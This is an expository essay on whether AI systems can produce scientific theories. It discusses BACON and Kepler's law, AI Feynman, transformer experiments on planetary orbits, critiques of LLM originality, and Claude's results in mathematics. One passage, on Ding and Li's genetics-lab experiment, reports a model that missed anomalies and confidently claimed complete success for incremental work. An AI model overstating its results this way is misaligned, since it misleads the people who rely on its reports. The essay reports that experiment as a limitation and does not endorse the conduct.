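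Another possibility is that AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation that found Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. The investigators judged that AI's own contribution was probably most of the reason the faster pace had continued. METR removed much of the evidence for this judgment from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot check it.

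The arithmetic in Cotra's post shows why someone who counted only chips would miss such a change. If effective compute is to grow twice as fast while the supply of chips grows at its old rate, all of the extra growth has to come from software, which must improve about two and a half to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so they would have to work perhaps four to nine times as fast to improve software at that rate.

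The blogger nostalgebraist is not convinced that AI caused the change at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he observes that OpenAI and Anthropic each had one change after which their models' scores rose about twice as fast. OpenAI's came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the change at OpenAI, since agents in 2024 were not good enough to have caused it.

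Both catching up and automated research would make a forecast based on compute too late. If OpenAI was catching up, the flat years before 2026 reflected one company's difficulties rather than a limit of the technology. If AI is speeding up research, the growth rate depends on how good the models are, so no fixed rate from the past will give the right date. Pachocki expects more surprises of this kind. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

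Replacing the old line with the new one does not justify predicting an early date for machine theorists, because OpenAI measured how well its models predict its own code, which a cosmologist has little reason to care about. A rapid fall in loss does make it riskier to assume that models will still be unable to do next year what they cannot do this year. Estimating when they will match theorists requires looking at the explanations they produce.

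## Whether finding laws in data amounts to theorising

Computer programs have recovered well-known scientific laws from data since the late 1970s. The researchers who wrote the first programs thought that their programs showed how people make discoveries, and that a machine could do every part of the process. Critics replied that people had done the hard part before the program started. A similar dispute has now arisen over neural networks, which can predict a planet's path very accurately without having anything like Newton's explanation of it.

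### Discovery as search

In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI, and two colleagues proposed that creative thinking uses the same processes as ordinary problem solving. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) explains that, on this view, creative work differs only in that its problems are vague and creative people keep at them for a long time.

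Simon understood problem solving as search. The solver begins in some state, has a few operations that change it, and looks for a state that meets a goal. There are usually too many sequences of operations to try, so the solver uses heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising operations but don't guarantee success. If the problem is to find a numerical law, the state is a table of measurements, the operations multiply or divide one column by another, and the goal is a column in which every entry is the same.

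If discovery is a search of this kind and someone can write down the heuristics, a computer can make discoveries. Popper denied that there is any logical method of having new ideas. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, agree that no method can guarantee a correct law but think it reasonable to ask for one that usually produces useful laws. Simon's group tested the idea by writing the heuristics into a program, giving it data like those the original scientist had, and checking whether it reached the same law.

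### How BACON reaches Kepler's third law

Pat Langley began the program, BACON, in 1978 and developed it through several versions with Simon and Gary Bradshaw. To relate two quantities it uses three rules:

- If two quantities rise together, define their ratio and look at its values.
- If one rises while the other falls, define their product and look at its values.
- If a quantity is nearly the same in every case, propose that it always has that value.

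Kepler's third law connects a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, with the time it takes to orbit it, P. The table gives modern values for three planets, with distance in units of Earth's average distance and time in years. The last three columns are the terms that the rules define.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
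| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together from Mercury to Jupiter, so the program defines the ratio D/P. This ratio falls from 1.606 to 0.439 as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P, which rises from 0.621 to 2.283. Dividing D²/P by D would only give D/P again. But D²/P rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies them, and their product, D³/P², is almost exactly 1 for all three planets. The third rule then proposes that it is always 1, which is Kepler's law.

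The steps work because in these units P equals D to the power 1.5. D/P is therefore D to the power −0.5, and D²/P is D to the power 0.5, so distance cancels out when the program multiplies them.

The entries in the last column are not quite equal, so somebody has to tell the program how much variation to ignore. The program will miss the law if this margin is too small, and may accept a wrong one if it is too large.

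The philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that the first version of BACON avoided this difficulty. Its data came from three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law perfectly. A later version found an equivalent law using the rate at which each real planet moves around the sky (0.986 degrees a day for the Earth).

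Ordinary people can also find Kepler's law in the data. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without telling them what the figures were. Four found the law and a fifth came close, using heuristics much like BACON's. Simon's group could take this as evidence that the program resembles human thought. But if four people in 14 can find the law once they have the two columns of figures, this step can hardly explain the years Kepler spent on the problem.

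### A program that invents a quantity

BACON's work on heat is better evidence for Simon's view, because there the program had to introduce a quantity that nobody had given it. If someone mixes equal masses of hot and cold water, the final temperature is the average of the two. If one of the liquids is mercury, the result is much closer to the temperature of the water. Chemists had data of this kind for decades before Joseph Black explained the pattern in about 1760. He gave each substance a number, its specific heat, and used it to weight the average:

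final temperature = (c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂) / (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)

Here m is mass, t is starting temperature and c is specific heat. Water has a specific heat of 1 and mercury about 0.033, so equal masses of water at 80 °C and mercury at 20 °C settle at about 78 °C, not 50 °C.

BACON changed one variable at a time and found how the final temperature depended on each. It had only names for the substances, such as "mercury", and could not multiply a name, so it gave each substance whatever number made the results come out right. Langley and Zytkow acknowledge that the law was true by definition at that point. It became an empirical claim when the program changed the other liquid in the mixture and the same numbers still worked.

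Simon's group could reasonably say that BACON had done more than fit a curve. Bradshaw and colleagues add that Black was probably helped by ideas the program lacked, above all that the total heat stays the same when things mix. They calculated that a program with this idea would need hardly any search, because it would start with the form of the law and use the data only to find the specific heats.

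### Why a law is not yet a theory

BACON's creators did not say that it produced theories. *A Framework for Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Nordhausen, 1986) classes Kepler's laws as empirical laws and reserves the word "theory" for claims from which scientists can deduce such laws. Langley and Zytkow illustrate the difference with gases. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, while the kinetic theory explains the relation by treating a gas as colliding particles. They regard the difference as one of degree, though the extremes differ greatly.

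Jupiter's moons show what Kepler's law leaves out. In the units of the table, D³/P² is 1 for every planet, but for the moons of Jupiter it is about 0.00096. Newton's theory accounts for both numbers. For a circular orbit, the pull of gravity must equal the force needed to keep the body turning:

GMm/D² = 4π²mD/P², and so D³/P² = GM/4π²

M is the mass of the central body, m is the mass of the orbiting one and G is a constant. The orbiting mass cancels, so all the planets share one value. The value for Jupiter's moons is smaller because Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

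Given the orbits of the planets and of Jupiter's moons, BACON could have attached one number to the Sun and another to Jupiter, as it did with water and mercury, and those numbers would have been proportional to the masses of the two bodies. But it would have had no reason to connect them with tides or falling stones. Newton's theory made that connection, which gave astronomers many more predictions to test.

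Laws often come well before the theories that explain them. Newton published his explanation of Kepler's third law in 1687, nearly seventy years after Kepler announced it. In the 1880s, Johann Balmer used only four measured spectral lines to find a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits, and Niels Bohr explained the formula about thirty years later. Law-finding programs could therefore be very useful to theorists without replacing them.

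### Who chose the variables

The best-known objection to BACON comes from Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), who argue that the central problem comes before the search. They call it "high-level perception", which means making sense of a mass of data in terms of concepts. People can see the same situation in many ways, depending on their goals. BACON never faces this problem because it starts with a tidy table. In a passage that Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they say that BACON "works only in a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data" and suggest that its designers relied on hindsight without realising it.

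Kepler's case supports them. He had to decide to compare average distance with period, and he spent years on other ideas. In 1596 he tried to explain the spacing of the planets by nesting the five regular solids inside one another, and he later looked for musical harmonies in their speeds. Even the distances in his data depended on a theory, because astronomers could not observe a planet's distance from the Sun directly and could work out the relative distances only after Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre.

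Someone also has to decide whether to believe the data. Heeffer examined BACON's rediscovery of the law of refraction, which says that when light passes from air into water, the sines of the two angles keep a constant ratio. BACON received the sines ready-made. For centuries, however, the standard data were Ptolemy's tables of angles. For light entering water at 10°, 20° and 30° from the vertical, his table gives refracted angles of 8°, 15.5° and 22.5°, and each further step is half a degree smaller than the last. The whole table fits this formula exactly:

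refracted angle = 0.825 × incoming angle − 0.0025 × (incoming angle)²

This law is wrong. At 80° it gives 50°, but the true figure is between 47° and 48°. The table's figures are so regular that Ptolemy, or someone after him, must have smoothed them to fit an arithmetical pattern. A program that looked for formulas in the table would have found the pattern and reported a perfect fit. Kepler did not find the sine law himself, but he noticed the even steps in a medieval version of the table and concluded that its author had adjusted the observations.

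BACON's defenders can reply that Bradshaw and colleagues never claimed to model the whole of science, and that they list gathering data and inventing instruments among the things they left out. Some human discoverers also started with data prepared by others. Balmer heard his four wavelengths in a lecture, and Black used figures from a textbook. If choosing the variables is essential to discovery, then Balmer didn't discover his formula, which is hard to accept.

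Later programs also took over some of the work that people had done for BACON. One of them, FAHRENHEIT, found the range over which each law held. It raised a variable in steps that doubled in size until the law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap to locate the limit. With a small amount of water at 30 °C and a large amount of mercury, it found that a simple form of Black's law held only if the mercury started between −18 °C and 142 °C. Outside that range the water would freeze or boil.

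Another reply is that programs may also be able to model changes of representation. Dedre Gentner and colleagues (1997) studied the long analogies that Kepler used while looking for a cause of planetary motion. They describe how an analogy can lead someone to redescribe a problem, and link this to a program that matches the structure of two situations. Chalmers and colleagues had already criticised that program on the same grounds as BACON, because people had written its descriptions with the intended analogies in mind. They also argue that a separate module could not supply the descriptions, because perceiving a situation and reasoning about it cannot be separated.

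The objection seems right about BACON, which could use only the columns of data it was given and could not look for better ones. But it does not show that machines in general cannot choose variables. LLMs are trained on text about a great many quantities and can suggest which to measure. Whether they can go beyond the concepts that people have already written down is a separate question.

### Symbolic regression

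BACON's successors use a method called symbolic regression. In ordinary regression, a scientist chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and a program finds the numbers that best fit the data. In symbolic regression, the program searches for the form as well. It builds formulas from a stock of variables and operations and looks for one that is accurate and short, because a long enough formula can fit any set of points.

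AI Feynman, which the physicists Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, made this search much more efficient by looking for ways to simplify the problem first. One of their examples is the force of gravity between two bodies, given as a table with nine inputs: the constant G, two masses, and three coordinates for each body. The program first uses the units of measurement to combine the nine inputs into six. It then trains a neural network to approximate the unknown formula, and tests the network for regularities. It finds, for instance, that moving both bodies by the same amount along an axis doesn't change the force, so it can replace their two coordinates on that axis with the difference between them. It also finds that the formula splits into two factors, each simple enough to identify separately.

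Udrescu and Tegmark tested the program on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all 100, while the best earlier software found 71. On a harder set, it found 90%, compared with 15% for earlier software. But they generated the test data from the equations and supplied the right variables with their units, so the objection that BACON was given its representations also applies here.

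Newer systems use LLMs to suggest formulas, in the same kind of loop as the bin-packing system, while ordinary software fits the constants. This brings in scientific knowledge, but it also means that the LLM may reproduce a famous equation from its training data. To reduce this risk, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-SRBench*, a set of 239 problems. Some are familiar equations rearranged into unfamiliar forms, and others contain invented terms. The best system they tested found the right formula, not merely one that fit the data well, 31.5% of the time. LLMs have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. Still, the contrast with AI Feynman's perfect score suggests that tests made of textbook equations may overstate how well a system can find laws.

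Other programs check whether a candidate formula follows from established theory. Researchers have done this for Kepler's third law, connecting the formula to Newtonian principles they supplied as axioms. Such a program can help explain a law if someone already has the theory.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Neural networks offer a different route, because they learn to predict without being given a list of candidate formulas. One might hope that a network that predicts well enough will have learned the theory in the process. Pachocki's argument that intelligence comes from learning to predict text depends on something like this hope.

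*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary motion. The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict each next position. They gave it only positions, which they had divided into 7,000 bins along each axis and coded as tokens, much as words are coded for an LLM.

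The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that from assuming the planet would stay put.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics by looking at how it generalised from a few examples. Any learner must make assumptions to go beyond its data, and its guesses reveal those assumptions. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends only on the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples whose answers depended only on these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, each copy should have given similar answers for orbits with similar values of these quantities.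 Instead, the copies often gave different answers for nearly identical orbits and similar answers for very different ones.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. They gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they ran symbolic regression on the network's answers to find the law it was in effect using. Five samples gave five different laws, all nonsense, and in three of them the force did not depend on distance. The task was possible, because a very simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

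The network could not have learned planets' masses from their orbits, because a planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass hardly affects its path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two true forces from each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but it did no better, and the law they extracted from it was again wrong.

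Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest a reason. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones, but often made mistakes when the researchers had them reconstruct the board. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. Training had rewarded the networks for tracking the board well enough to pick a next move, and many had learned little more.

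The result shows that accurate prediction, even in unfamiliar solar systems, is not enough to establish that a predictor has a theory. The orbit network may still have learned something about orbits. Kepler predicted them well without a law of gravity, so he might have failed the force test too. A better test for a theory is whether the predictor can apply what it has learned to a different kind of question.

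### What a change of design did

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the failure largely on how Vafa and colleagues presented the data. When each token stands for a bin of positions, the network has to learn from examples which bins are next to each other, such as 3,500 and 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a blurred map, in which points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that cannot measure distances accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

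More data would help only slowly. In small experiments with a single oscillating coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed this rule:

error ≈ 0.52 × (training tokens)^(−1.15) × (number of bins)^(1.33)

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At the scale Vafa and colleagues used, extra data brought diminishing returns.

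Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave coordinates to the network as ordinary numbers, added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back its input went. They report that with the first two changes the network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. With the third it developed internal quantities that corresponded to Newtonian forces.

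The arithmetic of motion explains why a shorter memory could have this effect. For a small time step, the next position is approximately:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to fit the ellipse, so a network given only the last two must estimate the acceleration from the planet's present position. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so to predict well the network has to learn something equivalent to the law of gravity.

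This weakens any claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian mechanics. It also revives the argument of Chalmers and colleagues in another form. Liu and colleagues knew that Newton's laws depend only on the present state of motion, and chose a design to match. They say, fairly, that this assumption is simple and much weaker than building in the laws themselves. Pablo Lemos and colleagues, by comparison, had recovered the law of gravity from orbital data in 2023 using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. Even so, networks with long and short memories could both predict orbits, and a researcher who had never heard of Newton would have needed another reason to prefer the short one.

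### What follows for general models

The orbit experiment cannot show that LLMs lack Newton's theory, because its network was tiny by current standards and was not trained on any text about physics. LLMs are trained on many texts that contain Newton's law, and they can state it, derive Kepler's laws from it and apply it to a new satellite.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three LLMs from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet with the Sun at the origin, along with ten values of the force, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to fill in the remaining values. The models did poorly on most of the five solar systems, and symbolic regression on their answers did not produce Newton's law.

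BACON's rules would solve this problem if someone supplied a column of distances. The outcome falls as distance rises, so the program would multiply the two. The product still falls, so it would multiply by distance again and find that outcome × distance² is constant. The LLMs had the coordinates and knew the law, but they had to recognise that distance mattered and that the unnamed outcome was a force. They seem to have failed more because they didn't see which theory applied than because they didn't know it.

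The test was also too small to support a general conclusion. The companies' models were closed, so Vafa and colleagues could not retrain them and run the full experiment. Current models are much stronger, and an agent that can write and run code could try an inverse-square law in seconds. The experiment still shows that a low prediction error, like the falling pretraining loss that OpenAI reported, can come from a collection of shortcuts that fail on a new kind of question.

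### What rediscovery can show

Rediscovery is a useful test because the right answer is already known. BACON showed that short, simple rules can find important laws in suitable data, which is good evidence against the view that finding a law takes a mysterious faculty. A failed rediscovery can also be informative if the researchers show, as Vafa and colleagues did, that the system could have found the answer.

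Knowing the answer also makes the test easier to pass. Researchers who know the law may adjust which columns a program receives, how much error it tolerates and how much of the past it sees until the law appears, without intending to cheat. A more convincing test would fix these settings in advance and include many irrelevant measurements and some faulty ones. For LLMs, it would also have to rule out that the model remembered the law, which is the purpose of a cutoff test.

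Programs of this kind have also found new laws. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulation of dark matter, applied symbolic regression to the network, and obtained a previously unknown formula that uses nearby matter to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. The formula was a law rather than a theory, because cosmologists still had to explain why it held.

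Hamilton's rule shows that theorising can involve much more than finding a formula. Given a table of relatedness, benefit, cost and whether a gene spread, symbolic regression could probably find rb > c in minutes. Hamilton's achievement was to see that relatedness belonged in the table, because relatives carry copies of the same genes, and to use that idea to explain many kinds of behaviour.

Proposing inflation was even less like what these programs do. The radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction. Given a table of those temperatures, BACON would apply its third rule, propose that the temperature is always the same, and stop. In his 1980 paper, Guth treated the same constancy as a puzzle, the horizon problem, and proposed a process that would explain it.

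## Whether models trained on past writing can produce new ideas

BACON and its successors start from measurements. LLMs start from text that people have already written, and many critics think this prevents them from proposing a new theory. Their argument is:

1. An LLM learns the patterns of existing text.
2. A new scientific theory departs from those patterns.
3. A system cannot produce anything that departs from the patterns it has learned.
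4. So an LLM can recombine existing ideas but cannot originate a theory.

If the argument is sound, a larger model trained on more text would have the same limit. Critics seldom state the third premise, but the conclusion depends on it.

### Three versions of the argument

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give the fullest version of the argument that such models cannot produce new ideas. They describe an LLM as a translation machine in a broad sense, because it restates existing knowledge in sentences that may be new. They imagine an LLM in 1633, trained on everything written by then. Most of that text put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's output would describe Galileo's view as delusional. It would more readily support the astrology of the eminent astronomer Tycho Brahe, because the model's only measure of a claim would be how often people had made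 it.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, and concluded that people could not fly. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought human flight was impossible. After Samuel Langley's attempt failed in 1903, *The New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

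Someone who matched their beliefs to this evidence would have given up. The Wrights' belief went beyond the evidence, which Felin and Holweg call a "data-belief asymmetry", and that belief guided what they tried to find out. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments that produced new data. Felin and Holweg argue that a system built to fit existing data cannot do this, though they concede in a footnote that future AI might.

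However, LeConte, Kelvin and Newcomb were human experts. A machine that repeated their views would have been wrong about flight, but it would have agreed with most leading scientists of the day. The example compares an ordinary machine with two exceptional people, whom Felin and Holweg admit they chose with hindsight.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes the narrower claim that machines won't overturn accepted ideas until developers find a way to reward them for questioning what they have learned. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he recalls that he excelled at exams but was a mediocre researcher, because he could not invent what he had not read in a book. He thinks LLMs are similar. They fill gaps between things people already know, which he calls "manifold filling", whereas Copernicus went against everything in what Wolf calls his training dataset. Later that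 year he told Fortune (2025) that in most great discoveries the answer that matters is the most interesting one, not the most likely.

Ding and Li (2025), in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch*, gave a model the role of a scientist in a computer-supported genetics laboratory. Its task was to work towards a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It made only incremental discoveries. Its hypotheses were not truly original, it missed anomalies in its results, and it confidently reported complete success.

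The experiment used ChatGPT-4, according to Ding's account for the French business school emlyon. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, so the results cannot support a title about generative AI in general. The experiment does identify a weakness worth testing for in newer models, because a scientist who overlooks anomalies has no basis for a new theory.

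### What models learn from text

The first premise is partly right. A review of AI in chemistry, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, observes that training makes a model more likely to follow the existing paradigm and does not teach it to question that paradigm. Scientists also learn from failed ideas, rejected grant applications and abandoned notebooks. *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization* points out that models trained on published research have no access to these.

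A model that has learned the patterns of text does not have to repeat the most common opinion in it. To predict text well, it must continue each author's writing as that author would, whether the author is Galileo or Ptolemy. An LLM in 1633 would have learned both kinds of argument, and its answer would have depended on the question. Its training data would also have included Kepler's planetary tables of 1627, which were far more accurate than the older ones, so it could have drawn on evidence as well as on how many writers held each opinion.

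Models lean towards consensus. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. The conjecture is, roughly, that a map built from polynomials is reversible as a whole if it is reversible near every point in a particularly uniform way. A couple of days later John Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open.

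So a Claude model overturned the consensus when a mathematician set it to work on the problem, but Claude repeated the old consensus when somebody asked about it. The thought experiment about 1633 covers only the second situation. Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude was at first sceptical of its own result related to the Riemann zeta function, possibly because it had learned in training that open problems are hard and AI models are limited. It reached the result after some encouraging prompts, which suggests that a person could correct for any bias from past writing in a few sentences.

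Training also goes beyond imitation, because reinforcement learning strengthens successful answers whether or not a person would have written them. A common version also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal outcome of that version is:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model trained only to imitate would give the correct answer to a problem one time in a million, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.05. The odds of the correct answer then rise by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the model gives it more than 99% of the time. In practice, training can't make the correct answer more likely until the model has produced it at least once, which would take about a million attempts.

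In the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a celebrated move, the 37th. It had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in ten thousand. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the 2016 program 100–0.

It is less clear how far this applies to LLMs. Yue and colleagues asked in 2025 whether reinforcement learning gave models abilities they had lacked after pretraining. Given enough attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many as the versions given this extra training. This suggests that the extra training mostly made rare good answers common. Even so, this does not show that models trained on past writing cannot be original, because a model trained only to predict text could already produce those answers occasionally.

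Some of Felin and Holweg's evidence is also out of date. They cited a set of visual puzzles, which François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help, to show the limits of models at the time. In December 2024, four months after their paper, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on these puzzles.

### Recombination in human theories

Human theorists recombine ideas too. Guth took supercooling from the physics of phase changes and applied it to the whole universe. Hamilton combined the theory of natural selection with a measure of relatedness that geneticists already used. Gene editing with CRISPR, one of Wolf's examples of a paradigm shift, put a known bacterial defence system to a new use. The Wright brothers studied Otto Lilienthal's notebooks. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* takes the historical record as evidence that scientific creativity in general combines existing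 ideas to solve problems.

Whether recombination is a limit depends on what the word means. If it covers every idea made out of existing concepts, then inflation and kin selection were recombinations, and a machine that could only recombine could still match the people who proposed them. If it means saying known things in new words, as in Felin and Holweg's comparison with translation, it would be a severe limit. But the claim that models can only do this is a claim about their output, and *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that people can at least partly test it.

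Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, so there is no shortage of possible combinations, but nearly all of them are worthless. The mathematician Henri Poincaré argued over a century ago that inventing consists largely of avoiding the useless ones. On this view, a machine's weakness, if it has one, would be in judging which combinations are useful, rather than in drawing its ideas from past writing.

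### A new construction in mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether models only restate what people have written, because a proof is either valid or not and specialists know which problems are open. The best example so far is the invariant subspace problem, which Claude settled in 2026.

An operator turns each vector in a space into another vector, in a way that preserves addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. For example, when a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, every operator has an invariant line, which lets mathematicians break complicated operators into simpler parts. The open problem was whether, in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, every bounded operator (one that cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor) has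 a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) describes the history. In 1954 Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that the answer is yes for compact operators, which behave somewhat like those in finite dimensions, and Victor Lomonosov extended this result in 1973. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators with no such subspace in Banach spaces, a more general kind of space. The question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. Enflo also argued that the answer is yes in a 2023 preprint.

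The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. On 14 November 2026 an internal research version of Claude found an operator with no invariant subspace of the required kind, and Anthropic published the five-page proof on 2 December. Claude built the operator as the limit of a sequence of simpler ones, which extend operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. Assuming that the limit has such a subspace leads to a contradiction. Go Check Yourself ran the computer version of the proof through three separate checking programs, which all accepted it, and confirmed that the proof concerned Hilbert spaces and not only Banach spaces (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

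Claude had earlier work to draw on. Nine days before it found the proof, it read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which stay fixed under every operator that commutes with the original one (two operators commute if applying them in either order has the same effect). Having no hyperinvariant subspaces is a weaker property than having no invariant subspaces, because an operator that lacks the former may still have ordinary invariant subspaces.

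OpenAI's operator does have invariant subspaces, because its construction separates blocks of the space with projections that commute with the operator, and the range of any such projection is invariant. Claude had to remove these projections without losing the rest of the argument, and did so by linking copies of the same block through small perturbations.

One could call this recombination, but only in a sense that also covers the work of Guth and Hamilton. The borrowed idea came from a recent source that also came from a machine. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines the methods in OpenAI's October release, classes the hyperinvariant construction as new and notes that it does not address the ordinary problem.

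The answer also had consequences that specialists had not expected to use. A universal operator contains a scaled copy of every other operator on its space. *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026), written while the problem was still open, shows that the answer is yes exactly when all the smallest invariant subspaces of a universal operator are one-dimensional. Mathematicians had studied these operators partly because they hoped to prove that the answer was yes. Since it is no, every universal operator on a Hilbert space must have a smallest invariant subspace with infinitely many dimensions.

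### Why a proof is not a theory of nature

Models trained on past text have now produced several new results in mathematics, and even one is enough to refute the general claim that no such system can produce anything new. Felin and Holweg allowed for "random flukes", but a valid five-page proof of a statement that specialists had failed for decades to settle is not plausibly a fluke.

This does not show that a model could have proposed inflation. Mathematicians had stated the invariant subspace problem precisely long before Claude worked on it, whereas Guth had to decide that the uniformity of the sky was a problem worth solving. A correct proof is also final, but many different theories can fit the same observations. Scientists must choose among them by their simplicity, range and further predictions, and no checking program can make that choice.

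Wolf anticipated results like these. In a postscript to his essay, he predicted that a model would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said this would not be a paradigm shift. He saw AlphaGo's famous move similarly, as an excellent answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go. In mathematics, a paradigm shift would be to connect fields that nobody had linked and so open up a new one. These results therefore don't refute his version of the argument, but it is now about which questions machines can come up with rather than whether they can produce anything new.

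A theory must also explain something. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, and Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asks whether anyone will ever understand it. A proof establishes its conclusion even when nobody can follow it, but a theory of nature that nobody could follow might predict well and still do much less of what scientists want from a theory.

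### Monofacts and the price of discovery

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied which features of training data help a model make correct statements it has never seen. Their answer depends on monofacts, facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If each document states one fact, the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents.

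The reasoning comes from a statistical method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and ten of them are of species she has recorded only once. The method estimates a 10% chance that the next bird will be of a species new to her list. If she had seen every species on the list many times, a new one would be unlikely. Similarly, a high monofact rate indicates that many facts are missing from the data.

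In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this method to explain hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs make with apparent confidence. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things occur. Such a model must give unseen statements a total probability close to the monofact rate. If nothing in the training data distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, nearly all of this probability falls on false ones. For example, no rule determines when a novel came out, so a model cannot infer the date if its training data doesn't include it.

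Uzunoglu and colleagues point out that discoveries are unseen statements too. In science, the data make some unseen statements more plausible than others, and they call the plausible but unsettled ones the frontier. If γ is the share of a model's frontier guesses that are true, then:

discoveries / false guesses = γ / (1 − γ)

A model makes one false guess for each discovery if half of its guesses are true, and nine if a tenth are true. The share of true guesses, γ, is lower when the guesses are bolder, so bolder guessing produces more errors for each discovery.

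They tested the idea on two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, neither trained on data from after August 2024. In the materials task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal structure without its composition, and had to give the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the genomics task, the model had to find a single change to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a specified level of activity in three types of human cell.

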